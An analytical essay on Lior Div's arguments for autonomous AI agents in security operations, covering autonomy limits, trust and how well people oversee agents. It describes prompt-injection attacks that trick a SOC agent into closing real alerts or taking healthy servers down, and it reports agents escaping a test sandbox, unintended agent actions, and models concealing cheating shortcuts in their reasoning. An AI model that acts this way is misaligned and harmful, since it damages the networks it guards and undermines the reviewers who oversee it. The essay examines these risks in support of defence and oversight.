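# Lior Div on human roles, trust and autonomy limits for AI agents in security

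## Lior Div and the work he wants agents to do

Lior Div is a security entrepreneur and the chief executive of 7AI, a Boston company that sells AI agents to defend organisations against cyberattacks. He thinks such agents should take over the repetitive work of investigating security alerts, while people supervise the agents and keep the tasks that call for judgement and imagination. His main reason is speed. Attackers now use AI, and he thinks a defence that waits for a person at every step will come too late.

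Here, an AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools to finish a task. Such agents would change the work of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

Div grew up in Israel and began his career as an officer in Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit that he likens to the US National Security Agency. He later worked for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In VentureFizz's *Episode 429*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says both jobs were offensive and involved planning and carrying out hacking operations. He then founded Cybereason with Yonatan Striem-Amit and ran it for 12 years. The company's software watches laptops and servers for signs of attack. In Alspach's *7AI CEO Lior Div On Building Up A 'Generational Company'* (2026), an interview for the trade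 publication CRN, Div says Cybereason had 1,500 employees at its peak and raised almost $1 billion.

He and Striem-Amit started 7AI in February 2024 and launched it publicly a year later with $36 million from investors. Lennon (2025) reports in *Agentic Security Firm 7AI Raises $130 Million* that the company raised another $130 million in December 2025, in a round led by the venture firm Index Ventures, for a total of $166 million. CRN's *7AI Raises $130M To Boost Agentic-Powered Security Operations* reported that 7AI put its own value at $700 million. Div wants it to grow to the size of Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike, two of the largest companies in the industry. He stands to gain if security teams accept his argument, because 7AI sells both the agents he recommends and the services of people who supervise them.

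### One alert, worked by hand

An alert is a security tool's warning of a possible attack. Suppose an email filter raises one about an email with an attachment, sent to someone in the accounts department. An analyst in the SOC begins with triage, sorting alerts into those to close and those to investigate. Many alerts are false positives, set off by harmless activity, and an experienced analyst can close some of these at a glance.

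This alert needs a closer look, so the analyst gathers context by checking who the recipient is, whether the sender has written before, and whether any database of known threats lists the file. The analyst then investigates whether the recipient opened the file and what happened next, which may involve several separate systems. The investigation ends in a verdict on whether the alert is harmless or a real attack. If the attack is real, the analyst moves on to remediation, which means stopping or undoing the attack, for example by cutting the computer off the network.

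Div (2026) writes in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that all this takes 30 minutes on a good day and often takes hours. Elastic, a software company describing its own security team, also gives 30 minutes for a manual investigation, and under three minutes with agents. Elastic built those agents on a product it sells, so both estimates come from vendors. Still, half an hour is a reasonable estimate for a job that involves querying several systems.

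Even at 30 minutes per investigation, an analyst who did nothing else would finish only 16 in an eight-hour shift. According to 7AI's glossary entry *What is an AI SOC agent?*, a modern SOC receives thousands of alerts a day and never opens most of them. Investigating 2,000 alerts would take 125 shifts, more than any team staffs for. Teams tune their tools to raise fewer alerts and look at the most serious ones first, so they can miss a real attack among alerts that seemed minor. They also risk alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them harmless. Lennon quotes Div as saying that the industry had spent two decades adding people and detection tools to deal with a rising volume of alerts, and that "the math just doesn't work".

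### Playbooks and agents

Security teams automated parts of this routine long before AI agents existed. They usually use a playbook, a fixed list of steps for handling one kind of alert. The steps follow if-then rules, such as deleting a message if its attachment matches a known malicious file.

Div set out his objection in October 2024, in Help Net Security's *How agentic AI handles the speed and volume of modern threats*. He grants that playbooks work well at the start of an investigation. A suspicious email has a few predictable parts, such as a link, text or an attachment, and a programmer can write a check for each. But if the attachment turns out to be malicious, the next step is to find out whether it ran on the recipient's computer and what it did there. That information is in a separate system, endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records the activity of programs on each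 machine. If the playbook has no branch for checking EDR, the automation stops and a person has to take over the case.

In Div's example, the agent opens the EDR investigation itself, although nobody scripted that step. It can do so because it works in a loop, in which the AI model reads the alert, queries a tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next tool or reach a verdict. 7AI splits the work among many agents. According to the company's launch announcement, one group identifies the type of threat behind an alert and dispatches specialist agents, which query different data sources in parallel. Others assemble the findings and estimate how far an attack has spread.

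The agents also use what they have learned about the customer. Div gives the example of an IP address that triggers an alert, though an internal database already lists it as the source of routine network scans. An agent connects the alert to that entry and closes it as benign, whereas an analyst keeping track of hundreds of cases might not remember the entry.

Div compares playbooks to trying to teach a self-driving car with if-then rules. The rules might be enough on a closed course, but the car fails on a busy street because new situations arise faster than anyone can write rules for them.

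This is a good account of why playbooks can't cover every case, but it gives no measure of how often an agent chooses well when left to choose. The agent's flexibility also makes it harder to review in advance. A team can read a playbook before it runs and know every action it might take, but it sees an agent's exact path only as the agent takes it or afterwards in the audit trail, a record of what the agent checked, found, concluded and did. Div says that 7AI's agents always leave one. The attachment example also overstates the advantage of agents, since any team that has met the case once can add the missing branch to its playbook. Agents offer help with cases that nobody foresaw, and relief from writing and maintaining the branches.

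A SOC can use both fixed rules and agents. 7AI's *ISACA Jacksonville · April 17, 2026 · Session 2* (2026), a talk for security professionals, advertised its approach with the words "No playbooks". At Elastic, however, fixed queries written in advance close the obvious false positives at no AI usage cost, and agents investigate the rest. For alerts that are both common and predictable, fixed rules are cheap and a person can check them line by line.

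### Human and non-human work

Div wants to hand agents what he calls "non-human work", the security tasks that are necessary but repetitive. He introduced the idea publicly in *Hello, World. 7AI Emerges from Stealth. Here We Go* (2025), the post that announced the company. He wrote that the industry had spent a decade trying to make people more efficient at tasks that were never meant for people. The post lists triaging alerts, adding context to them, correlating data from different systems and searching for known threats. Div assigned complex investigations, strategy and threat hunting (looking for intruders that no alert has revealed) to humans.

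A year later he offered the rule of thumb that an agent can probably do repetitive, perhaps boring toil, while people should do work that takes strategy, creativity and a grasp of the full picture. 7AI markets this division of labour as PLAID, for "People-Led, AI-Driven".

Div wants analysts to move from being "in the loop", where they must approve each decision or action before it takes effect, to being "on the loop", where the agent acts within set limits while they supervise and can step in. He said on the VentureFizz podcast that a person in the loop keeps the machine from working at machine speed. After new AI coding tools came out in November 2025, he had reached the same view about his own engineers, that the AI should write the code and people should tell it what to build. In October 2026 he was still correcting listeners who took him to mean that a SOC no longer needs people. "This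 is false", he said in the interview that Alspach wrote up, explaining that people's jobs change.

Div's rule of thumb divides tasks by how they feel to the person doing them, so it would relieve analysts of work few want to keep, such as writing the same database query over and over. But tedium is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. Closing an alert as harmless is among the most repetitive tasks in a SOC, yet a team can miss a real attack by doing it wrongly, because nobody goes back to a closed alert without a reason. A customer deciding what to delegate would want to know how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone would notice it, and Div's rule doesn't address either question.

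The line between human and agent work has also been blurred from the start. Div's launch post counts hunting among the work people want to do, yet the press release below it lists threat hunting among the tasks 7AI automates. By 2026 he was promising customers "autonomous threat hunting" as part of a larger product, according to CRN's *How 7AI Is Rebuilding The SOC Around Agentic AI*, while *Fighting Fire with Fire* described agents freeing analysts to hunt. These accounts can both be true if agents run the routine searches and people pursue the unusual ones. But "human work" then describes what agents cannot yet do well, or what 7AI does not yet sell, and the category will shrink as the software improves.

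In the launch post, Div rejected other vendors' talk of replacing "L1" analysts, the most junior grade in a SOC. Yet triage and gathering context are much of what junior analysts do. SiliconANGLE's *New 7AI platform deploys autonomous AI agents to streamline security operations* (2025) remarked that 7AI's language echoed that of other AI companies looking to replace jobs. Whether 7AI's message differs from that of other vendors in practice depends on what employers do with the hours they save.

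### The argument from speed

The tedium and volume of the work are reason enough to try agents, but Div thinks attackers make the need urgent. He traces 7AI to a conversation he and Striem-Amit had with OpenAI's head of product around the release of ChatGPT. Having worked in offensive operations, they asked what an attacker would do with such a tool, and concluded that abilities once limited to governments would soon be available to anyone.

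Div (2026) makes the argument most fully in *The Cyber AI Parity Window*. In earlier decades, he writes, states developed new methods of attack in secret and used them for years before defenders caught up. AI reached both sides at the same time, through commercial products. This gives defenders a rare chance to keep pace, which they will lose if they keep investigating by hand.

Div's evidence comes from the annual threat report of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks criminal and state hackers. The central figure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move onto another system. Div quotes the numbers correctly. In criminal intrusions during 2025, the average breakout time was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls that average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about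 48 minutes that year.

Comparing the average with the half hour that a manual investigation takes on a good day makes Div's point clear. An analyst who picked up the alert the moment the intruder broke in would reach a verdict just after the intruder had moved to a second machine. In practice, the alert may come after the break-in and then wait in a queue.

The other figures are weaker evidence. Div says 7AI's agents finish an investigation in minutes, and Elastic's take up to three minutes, so an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds would outpace both. Only a defence that blocks the move automatically, before any investigation, would be in time. The 29-minute average covers criminal intrusions in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Div also cites an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which he later shortens to a rise in "AI-enabled attacks". CrowdStrike counted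 attacks by groups that use AI, regardless of how much AI contributed to each one. CrowdStrike also sells security software, so it has an interest in customers feeling hurried.

Div cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. By his account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and human operators stepped in at only four to six critical points. He sees this as a sign of where attacks are heading, and he is probably right. The attackers also kept the critical decisions for themselves, even though they ran the operation at machine speed.

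The analyst spends much of the half hour collecting and reading data. If agents cut that part to three minutes, an analyst facing an average intrusion has about 25 minutes left to read the verdict and approve cutting off the computer, as long as the alert came promptly and someone is at the desk. The CrowdStrike average is therefore a strong argument for letting agents investigate, but a weaker one for letting them act without approval. Div would reply that attackers with AI can launch far more attacks at once, and that approvals queue up just as investigations do. The length of those queues depends on how many alerts the agents judge to be real attacks, because the harmless ones need no remediation.

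## How much agents may do without asking

In his October 2024 interview with Help Net Security, Div said people were still hesitant to trust fully autonomous systems with critical responses. He initially proposed a hybrid in which the agent would investigate and explain each step, and an analyst would review and approve any action before the agent took it.

His company was already advertising agents with more autonomy. That same month, 7AI's marketing chief, Nate Burke (2024), in *What is Agentic Security?*, defined the category as handling responses to alerts "without the need for human intervention". The e-book he was promoting, 7AI's *The Agentic Security Revolution*, described agents that find every computer at risk from a new strain of malware, quarantine them all and start patching, "all without human oversight". The interview and the e-book could have given a buyer different expectations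 of how much the product would do without asking.

### From approving actions to approving policies

In July 2025, 7AI announced "autonomous remediation", which let customers authorise agents to isolate a compromised computer or block malicious traffic within limits set by the customer in an authorisation policy (7AI, 2025). The release used the phrase "End-to-End Autonomous Operations" in its headline and described the platform as the first to handle the entire security workflow through agents. Div's quoted remarks in the release were about jobs. In a 2026 interview with CRN, ahead of a launch planned for June, he said 7AI was "transforming from an investigation-only company" into one that covers detection through response. That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 claim that its platform already handled the entire workflow.

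An authorisation policy moves the human decision earlier. For example, a manager approves in advance the isolation of any laptop that meets certain conditions, instead of approving each isolation separately. This is what being on the loop means for remediation, and in February 2026 Div made being on the loop the goal for analysts generally. He said that "trust is earned, not given", and described a customer that began with agents handling 25% of its alerts and expected to reach 95% by the end of the year. Those percentages measure the share of alerts the agents handle, not how often an agent changed anything on the customer's network without asking.

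The policy is a set of rules written in advance, much like the playbooks that Div criticises for failing to foresee every case. But it can fail more safely than a playbook. If the policy lists only the permitted actions, an unforeseen case goes to a person, and the customer loses time but avoids an unwanted action.

Div set out a full sequence for giving agents more autonomy in August 2026, in 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*. Customers start with agents that can only read data, summarise the evidence and recommend a response, while people decide. Once customers trust the investigations, they turn on automatic remediation "for the cases where the evidence is unambiguous". Agents then study past investigations and recommend changes to the detection rules, so that noisy alerts stop firing. Threat hunting comes last. Div wrote that he had expected large companies to take years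 to trust autonomous investigation, but that they took months.

The sequence puts remediation second and hunting last, although remediation can do more harm. Hunting mostly involves reading data, so a bad hunt wastes time, whereas cutting off the wrong server can stop a business. The order fits 7AI's product launches better than it fits the potential for harm. The company announced remediation in July 2025 and, according to its blog, threat hunting in June 2026. Changes to detection rules also carry an easily overlooked risk, because a bad change can suppress an alert that would have revealed an attack. Div has agents only recommend these changes, so a person can refuse them.

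Div's post responded to an essay by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who wrote that AI triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts "before humans are looped in". Div concluded that the debate over whether the technology was ready for security operations had ended. But Brockman was describing triage, with people joining afterwards, so his statement is good evidence for letting agents investigate first but doesn't show whether they should be allowed to remediate.

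In the October 2026 conference interview that Alspach wrote up, Div described a single technology that writes detections, investigates and responds in a continuous loop, in place of staff watching screens around the clock. He still saw a need for people, because "you always want to trust people".

Over two years, Div has moved from having people approve each action to having them approve the rules agents follow. He still holds that people stay in charge and that customers should give agents more freedom gradually.

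### Who leads in "People-Led, AI-Driven"

Under PLAID, according to 7AI's *Building a foundation for AI in security* (2026), customers "set the guardrails", define which cases agents act on and which they escalate to a person, and lead strategy. The company calls this arrangement "Autonomous in execution, human in direction".

The people supervising the agents may also work for 7AI. The company offers engineers who configure the agents for each customer and a response team that carries out authorised actions on the customer's systems. In May 2026 it launched PLAID ELITE, in which agents investigate continuously and 7AI's engineers add "the context and judgment that expertise actually requires", as its security chief, Israel Barak, told SiliconANGLE (2026). For a small company with no staff working overnight, this may be the only way to have an expert on the loop. But the customer is buying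 the agent and its supervisor from the same firm, and that supervisor has less reason than an outsider to report that the agent is doing badly.

7AI admits that AI makes mistakes "out of the box" and lacks context. It compares PLAID to Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, which has staff ready to help when a passenger pushes a button. The comparison makes supervision look easier than it is, because a taxi that needs help can usually pull over and wait, but an agent that waits during a real attack gives the intruder more time.

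Nir Soudry, 7AI's head of research and development, has said more than Div about accountability. In Kalache's podcast interview *AI vs. AI*, he says accountability "will continue to belong to people", who define the policies, check that the system follows them, and configure it to escalate a decision whenever the AI is uncertain.

Soudry would treat a new agent like a junior analyst, giving it a small job first and larger ones if it does well. It might start by investigating alerts that nobody has time for, such as an overnight login through a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. The customer gives the agent the instructions a new analyst would get, and corrects its findings. If developers keep making test storage public and then deleting it, the team can tell the agent to close those alerts. If storage holding sensitive data becomes public, the team may want the agent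 to replace any exposed passwords at once. Soudry expects the system to become more accurate after "a week or two". Once both sides have reviewed its work and trust it, the customer can let it make more sensitive fixes.

This is a sensible way to start, but two weeks of routine alerts may not include a serious attack. Escalation also works only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong, because a confident mistake never reaches the person meant to catch it.

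Soudry expects reactive security to become "fully autonomous" within a few years, with people setting policy and software investigating and remediating every alert. Div's August post is more cautious and limits automatic remediation to unambiguous cases. Both men can say that people remain in charge, but in the future Soudry expects, people would not decide individual cases.

### The case against acting alone

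The best-known opposition comes from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner. Its *Predict 2025*, subtitled "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC", argues that people "will always contribute critical skills". A later Gartner report, *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025), recommends automating single tasks rather than the whole process. Div can accept most of this, since he also wants people in the SOC. Gartner's argument conflicts more directly with Soudry's forecast and with 7AI's "end-to-end" advertising.

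Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sets a stricter condition. "Every single thing that AI does needs to be validated by the analyst," she says in *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, an interview published by Tines, which sells automation software. She says this is because the security analyst, not the AI, is responsible for the outcome. Div replies that requiring a person at every step limits the AI to human speed.

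Each seems to be right about a different part of the job. Suppose a SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day and a check takes five minutes. Checking every verdict would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts, which few teams could staff. But Soudry says 7AI's agents typically find about 90% of alerts to be harmless. Checking only the other 200 would take about 17 hours, or roughly two shifts. Most organisations large enough to receive 2,000 alerts a day could staff that, so delay at night or during a very fast attack is a better reason to give up approvals for remediation than the number of approvals.

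Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, doubts that agents know enough about the networks they would be changing. His essay *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he calls a rant, argues that crucial facts often exist only in someone's head, while the official inventory of systems may be years out of date. He also expects inventive attackers to outwit automated defences, at least for now. At a Gartner conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive, Chuvakin classed autonomous response to intrusions as plausible but risky. He had seen many models recommend actions that made no sense for the network. He still wants machines to fix some problems themselves in the far future.

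Better models may weaken Chuvakin's point about inventive attackers, but no model can look up a fact that nobody recorded. 7AI responds by collecting such facts. Its engineers model what is normal for each customer, and customers can add their own procedures. In an example from 7AI's 2025 release, an agent accepts a salesperson's login through a VPN provider their company allows, but treats the same person's login through another provider as suspicious. This works for exceptions that people remember to mention, but is less help when nobody mentions that an old, seemingly idle server runs the payroll once a month.

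Shutting down such a server by mistake is the most obvious danger of automatic remediation. Splunk, a Cisco company that competes with 7AI, argues in a sponsored article that an AI taking systems offline could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* adds that an analyst who misreads the evidence cuts off one machine, while an agent making the same mistake could act on thousands at once. Their reasoning holds even though both companies sell security products. Div's answer is to combine authorisation policies with unambiguous evidence, which would prevent many such errors if customers write the policies well.

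Attackers can also try to deceive the agent through the data it reads. In a technique called prompt injection, they hide commands in an email, a file name or a log entry, because AI models don't reliably separate information from instructions. Kaspersky warns that a single manipulated log field could be enough. An attacker might use hidden text to claim that the IT department has approved a malicious file, so that the agent closes the alert, or to make a healthy server look infected, so that the agent takes it down.

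Div came closest to replying in 2024, when he told Help Net Security that security agents are specialised and that "they can't make decisions outside of the scope of their role". Even if that were always true, it wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent whose role is to close harmless alerts is still acting within that role when an attacker tricks it into closing a real one.

Recent events also show that agents can exceed their assigned roles. Div recounts in 7AI's August post that OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026, exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The OpenAI agents were running with reduced safeguards, and neither company was testing 7AI's product.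 But 7AI's 2024 e-book names OpenAI's models as part of the company's platform, so a role description alone is poor protection. The limits need to be enforced by controls the model can't override, such as the permissions on the accounts it uses.

Div instead concludes from the OpenAI incident that attackers will soon have the same abilities and defenders must hurry. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to the agents that defenders install.

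Kaspersky describes several proposed safeguards. One removes suspicious text from log entries and checks each action against the organisation's access policies before the agent can carry it out. Another lets AI investigate but leaves high-impact decisions, such as isolating a computer, to fixed code. A framework called Trusted Autonomy sorts tasks by risk, fully automating routine data gathering and requiring human approval for anything that could do widespread damage. These designs bring back some of the rigid rules Div wants to escape, in the places where such rules are most useful.

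Soudry and Mellen agree that people must answer for what an agent does, but it remains unsettled which people are legally responsible. The vendor looks responsible if an agent breaks the authorisation policy, and the customer does if the policy was reckless. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent follows a reasonable policy but acts on a wrong verdict, because the customer authorised the action and 7AI supplied the verdict. Div has written that 7AI will "take responsibility for outcomes". The value of that promise depends on the contract, particularly on whether it requires 7AI to pay for an outage.

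### How sure is sure enough

Div would let agents act when the evidence is "unambiguous", but he doesn't say how certain an agent must be. The right level of certainty depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let *F* be the cost of a wrongful action, such as cutting off a healthy machine, and let *L* be the extra loss from waiting for a person when the attack is real. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

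*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Machine | Cost of a wrongful action (*F*) | Cost of delay in a real attack (*L*) | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Payment server | $1 million | $500,000 | about 67% |

At the laptop's threshold, a team would cut off about 99 healthy machines for every infected one. This would be barely worthwhile, costing $49,500 in lost work to avoid a $50,000 loss. Applying the same threshold to the payment server would be far too costly, but a standard strict enough for the server would leave many infected laptops connected while their alerts waited for approval. No single standard of "unambiguous" evidence suits both machines, so a customer needs a separate threshold for each kind of action.

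The threshold also depends on how quickly an analyst can respond. If one can respond within two minutes, the delay in isolating the laptop might cost only $500, and the threshold rises to 50%. The same customer might sensibly require approval during the day and allow automatic isolation at night. The formula assumes that *p* is accurate, but an attacker who wants the payment server offline can plant evidence that raises it. This is a reason to keep a person involved even when the evidence looks overwhelming.

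A similar calculation applies to closing an alert. If a five-minute check costs $5 and a missed attack costs $50,000, skipping the check saves money on average only when the chance of a real attack is below 0.01%. On these figures, an agent should be far more certain before it closes an alert than before it isolates a laptop. The exception is an alert that nobody would have opened anyway, where even an imperfect agent is an improvement, so Soudry's advice to begin with neglected alerts makes sense.

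### What security teams allow

Most security teams were still close to Div's 2024 position when Darktrace, which sells AI security software, surveyed them in late 2025. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC could act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% said it could act only with human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations. Yet 67% said they were using agentic AI, so most teams with agents did not let them act independently. About three-quarters said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better.

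Darktrace and the research company AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, online, in October and November 2025. The answers show what respondents believed about their SOC. Among security chiefs, 18% said AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much their organisations have automated. The survey is a year old, and practice may have changed since. A 2026 survey of 1,350 decision-makers for Arctic Wolf, another security vendor, still found many organisations reluctant to trust AI with autonomous security decisions, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026).

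In Asplund's interview *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, the unnamed security chief of one large buyer, a Fortune 500 company, explained its caution. The company's agents look for duplicate alerts and false positives, and people make the final decision on every action and closure. When asked what an agent might do alone within a year, the security chief chose closing duplicates and false positives. Closing a duplicate is low-risk as long as the original stays open, but closing a supposed false positive is safe only if the agent is right about it.

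## Whether explanations and track records justify trust

According to Div, security teams have reason to believe an agent's verdicts because they can read how the agent reached each one and compare its verdicts with those of their own analysts.

In 2024 Div told Help Net Security that 7AI's agents are "not a black box", because the audit trail shows which tools they used, how they made decisions and what actions they took. The company now calls this the "glass box", though it doesn't attribute the term to Div by name. In its July 2026 post, 7AI promises that analysts and auditors can inspect the full trail behind every verdict, including the agent's reasoning.

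In 7AI's August 2026 post about OpenAI, Div described watching senior analysts, early on, re-run the agents' investigations step by step, looking for a mistake that would justify their doubts. After weeks of finding none, they gave the agents more work. Div concludes that trust determines how fast AI is adopted, because attackers can take chances with it while defenders must answer for every conclusion. He also says that correct verdicts matter more than volume, since an agent that handles a million alerts and misjudges the crucial one has failed. By his account, the teams moving fastest compare the agents with their best analysts until the two agree often enough to justify giving the agents more autonomy.

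Div was surprised that this process took months instead of years. In Burke's *7 Things We've Learned* (2026), a set of notes from 7AI's leaders, he recalls that buyers used to ask whether AI worked in security at all. By February 2026 they were asking how to trust the partners who would make it work for them. This change suggests that buyers were convinced quickly, but whether they had good reason to be depends on what their checks could have caught.

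### What an agreement rate can hide

An agent's rate of agreement with analysts is a poor measure of its performance because real attacks are rare among alerts. In an invented example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 20 of them real attacks, and a perfect analyst judges them all. An agent that closes every alert as harmless agrees with the analyst on 99.8% of them. An agent that catches 15 of the attacks and wrongly flags 30 harmless alerts agrees on 99.65%.

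| Agent | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts flagged | Agreement with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Investigates | 15 of 20 | 30 | 99.65% |

The agent that never flags anything is useless but scores higher, so a team that granted autonomy at 99.7% agreement would give it to that agent and not to the one that catches attacks. Analysts would soon notice that failure, but they might not notice an agent that had become slightly too ready to close alerts, because it would agree with them more often on harmless alerts, which are the majority, while missing more attacks.

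Two agents with nearly equal scores can also need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review about 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

A team would learn more from the miss rate, the share of real attacks that the agent closes as harmless. But a perfect record on only a few attacks is weak evidence of a low miss rate. An agent with a true miss rate of *m* catches 20 attacks in a row with probability (1 − *m*)^20, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 14%. So an agent that has caught 20 attacks out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to catch about 300 attacks without a miss.

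At 2,000 alerts a day, the SOC in the example would see 300 real attacks in 75 days, so Div's "months" could be long enough to establish an overall miss rate. They are too short for rare kinds of attack. If one attack in 20 involved a stolen administrator account, the SOC would need about four years to see 300 of those. This is a reason to report results by alert type, and to give an agent autonomy over, for example, phishing emails while people still review its verdicts on administrator accounts.

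The re-runs Div describes are a weaker test than they sound, because missed attacks are hidden among the many closed alerts. The agent that caught 15 attacks closed 9,955 alerts, five of which were real attacks. An analyst who re-ran 500 of them at random would have about a 23% chance of finding any of the five, and the work would take 250 hours at half an hour each. Senior analysts could easily go weeks without finding a mistake by an agent that misses a quarter of all attacks. Div doesn't say how many investigations his customers' analysts re-ran or how they chose them. If they picked the cases that looked most doubtful, their chances were better.

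An agreement rate also uses the analyst's verdict as the correct answer, so an attack that both the agent and the analyst miss counts as a success.

Planted attacks avoid both problems. The security team, or outsiders it hires, simulates an attack on the team's own network, so the correct verdict is known in advance. If an agent catches all 100 of 100 planted attacks, its miss rate for similar attacks is below about 3%, at the same level of confidence. Testers can't plant methods they haven't thought of, so the team should also trace every real attack discovered later and check whether an agent had closed an alert about it.

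### What the written reasons are worth

An audit trail contains an agent's queries and the replies it got, along with the reasons given for its verdict. Ordinary software can log the queries and replies, and an analyst can rerun a query to see whether the result matches. But the AI model writes the reasons itself, and they may leave out whatever drove the verdict.

Training can widen that gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of cheating shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer should therefore treat an agent's written reason as a claim to check, although this result doesn't show how often 7AI's agents omit their real reasons.

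A team can test an agent's explanation by changing the evidence it cites and running the case again. Suppose an agent says it closed a login alert because the employee used an approved VPN provider. If the team swaps in an unapproved provider and the agent still closes the alert, it had some other reason for its original verdict.

A trail can also be accurate and still mislead, because it lists only what the agent looked at. An agent might close the alert about the email attachment without checking whether the file ran on the recipient's computer. A reviewer would then have to notice that this check was missing from the record. A list of the checks expected for each type of alert would help.

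Even so, 7AI is right to keep a record of the steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers can't reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone. But the record is useful only if the people who read it find the mistakes.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to judge whether the agents worked. Recent experiments suggest that people overestimate how well they can do this.

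*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a detailed list of its steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A better-designed audit trail could likewise make analysts more confident in a verdict without helping them judge it more accurately.

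A browser game produced a similar result on a much larger scale. Players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The game is not an academic study, and about 34% of its commands were threats, far more than in real work. Players stopped most of the plainly destructive commands but missed about a third of those that could leak passwords or other data. They approved the most-missed command 65% of the time, although the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the command would send data to an outside address.

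Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the same weakness under more realistic conditions. While 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, researchers replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check as part of its product and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an analyst protecting an employer's network. The drop in refusals during a session is still a serious problem for any system that relies on people to approve one action after another.

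In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks, so nothing on the screen warned of the mistake. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. Among those who missed one, 79% of the confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

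A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. In their earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described the same habit: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

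These findings support Div's case against requiring approval for every action, because a person who approves out of habit adds delay but little safety. Anthropic's usage data also support it. Users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

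The same findings weaken Div's use of the track record as a reason for trust. His senior analysts were better placed than most of these participants, since they were experienced, sceptical and repeating the work themselves. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, and people who spotted a fault had spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it. But every week without a mistake gives an analyst less reason to look closely, so reviewers are likely to become less careful just as Div's scheme gives agents more autonomy.

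Feedback may slow that decline. Participants in the programming study fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions. Practice may explain some of the gain, and their confidence matched their results no better than before. Planted attacks would give analysts the same kind of feedback, so a SOC could use them to test its reviewers as well as its agents.

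### What SOC staff think

None of these experiments involved analysts judging security alerts. Thurner, Jost and colleagues came closer in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) by interviewing 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Most valued them for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. As they handed more work to the models, their main worry shifted from false positives to missing real attacks because they relied too much on AI.

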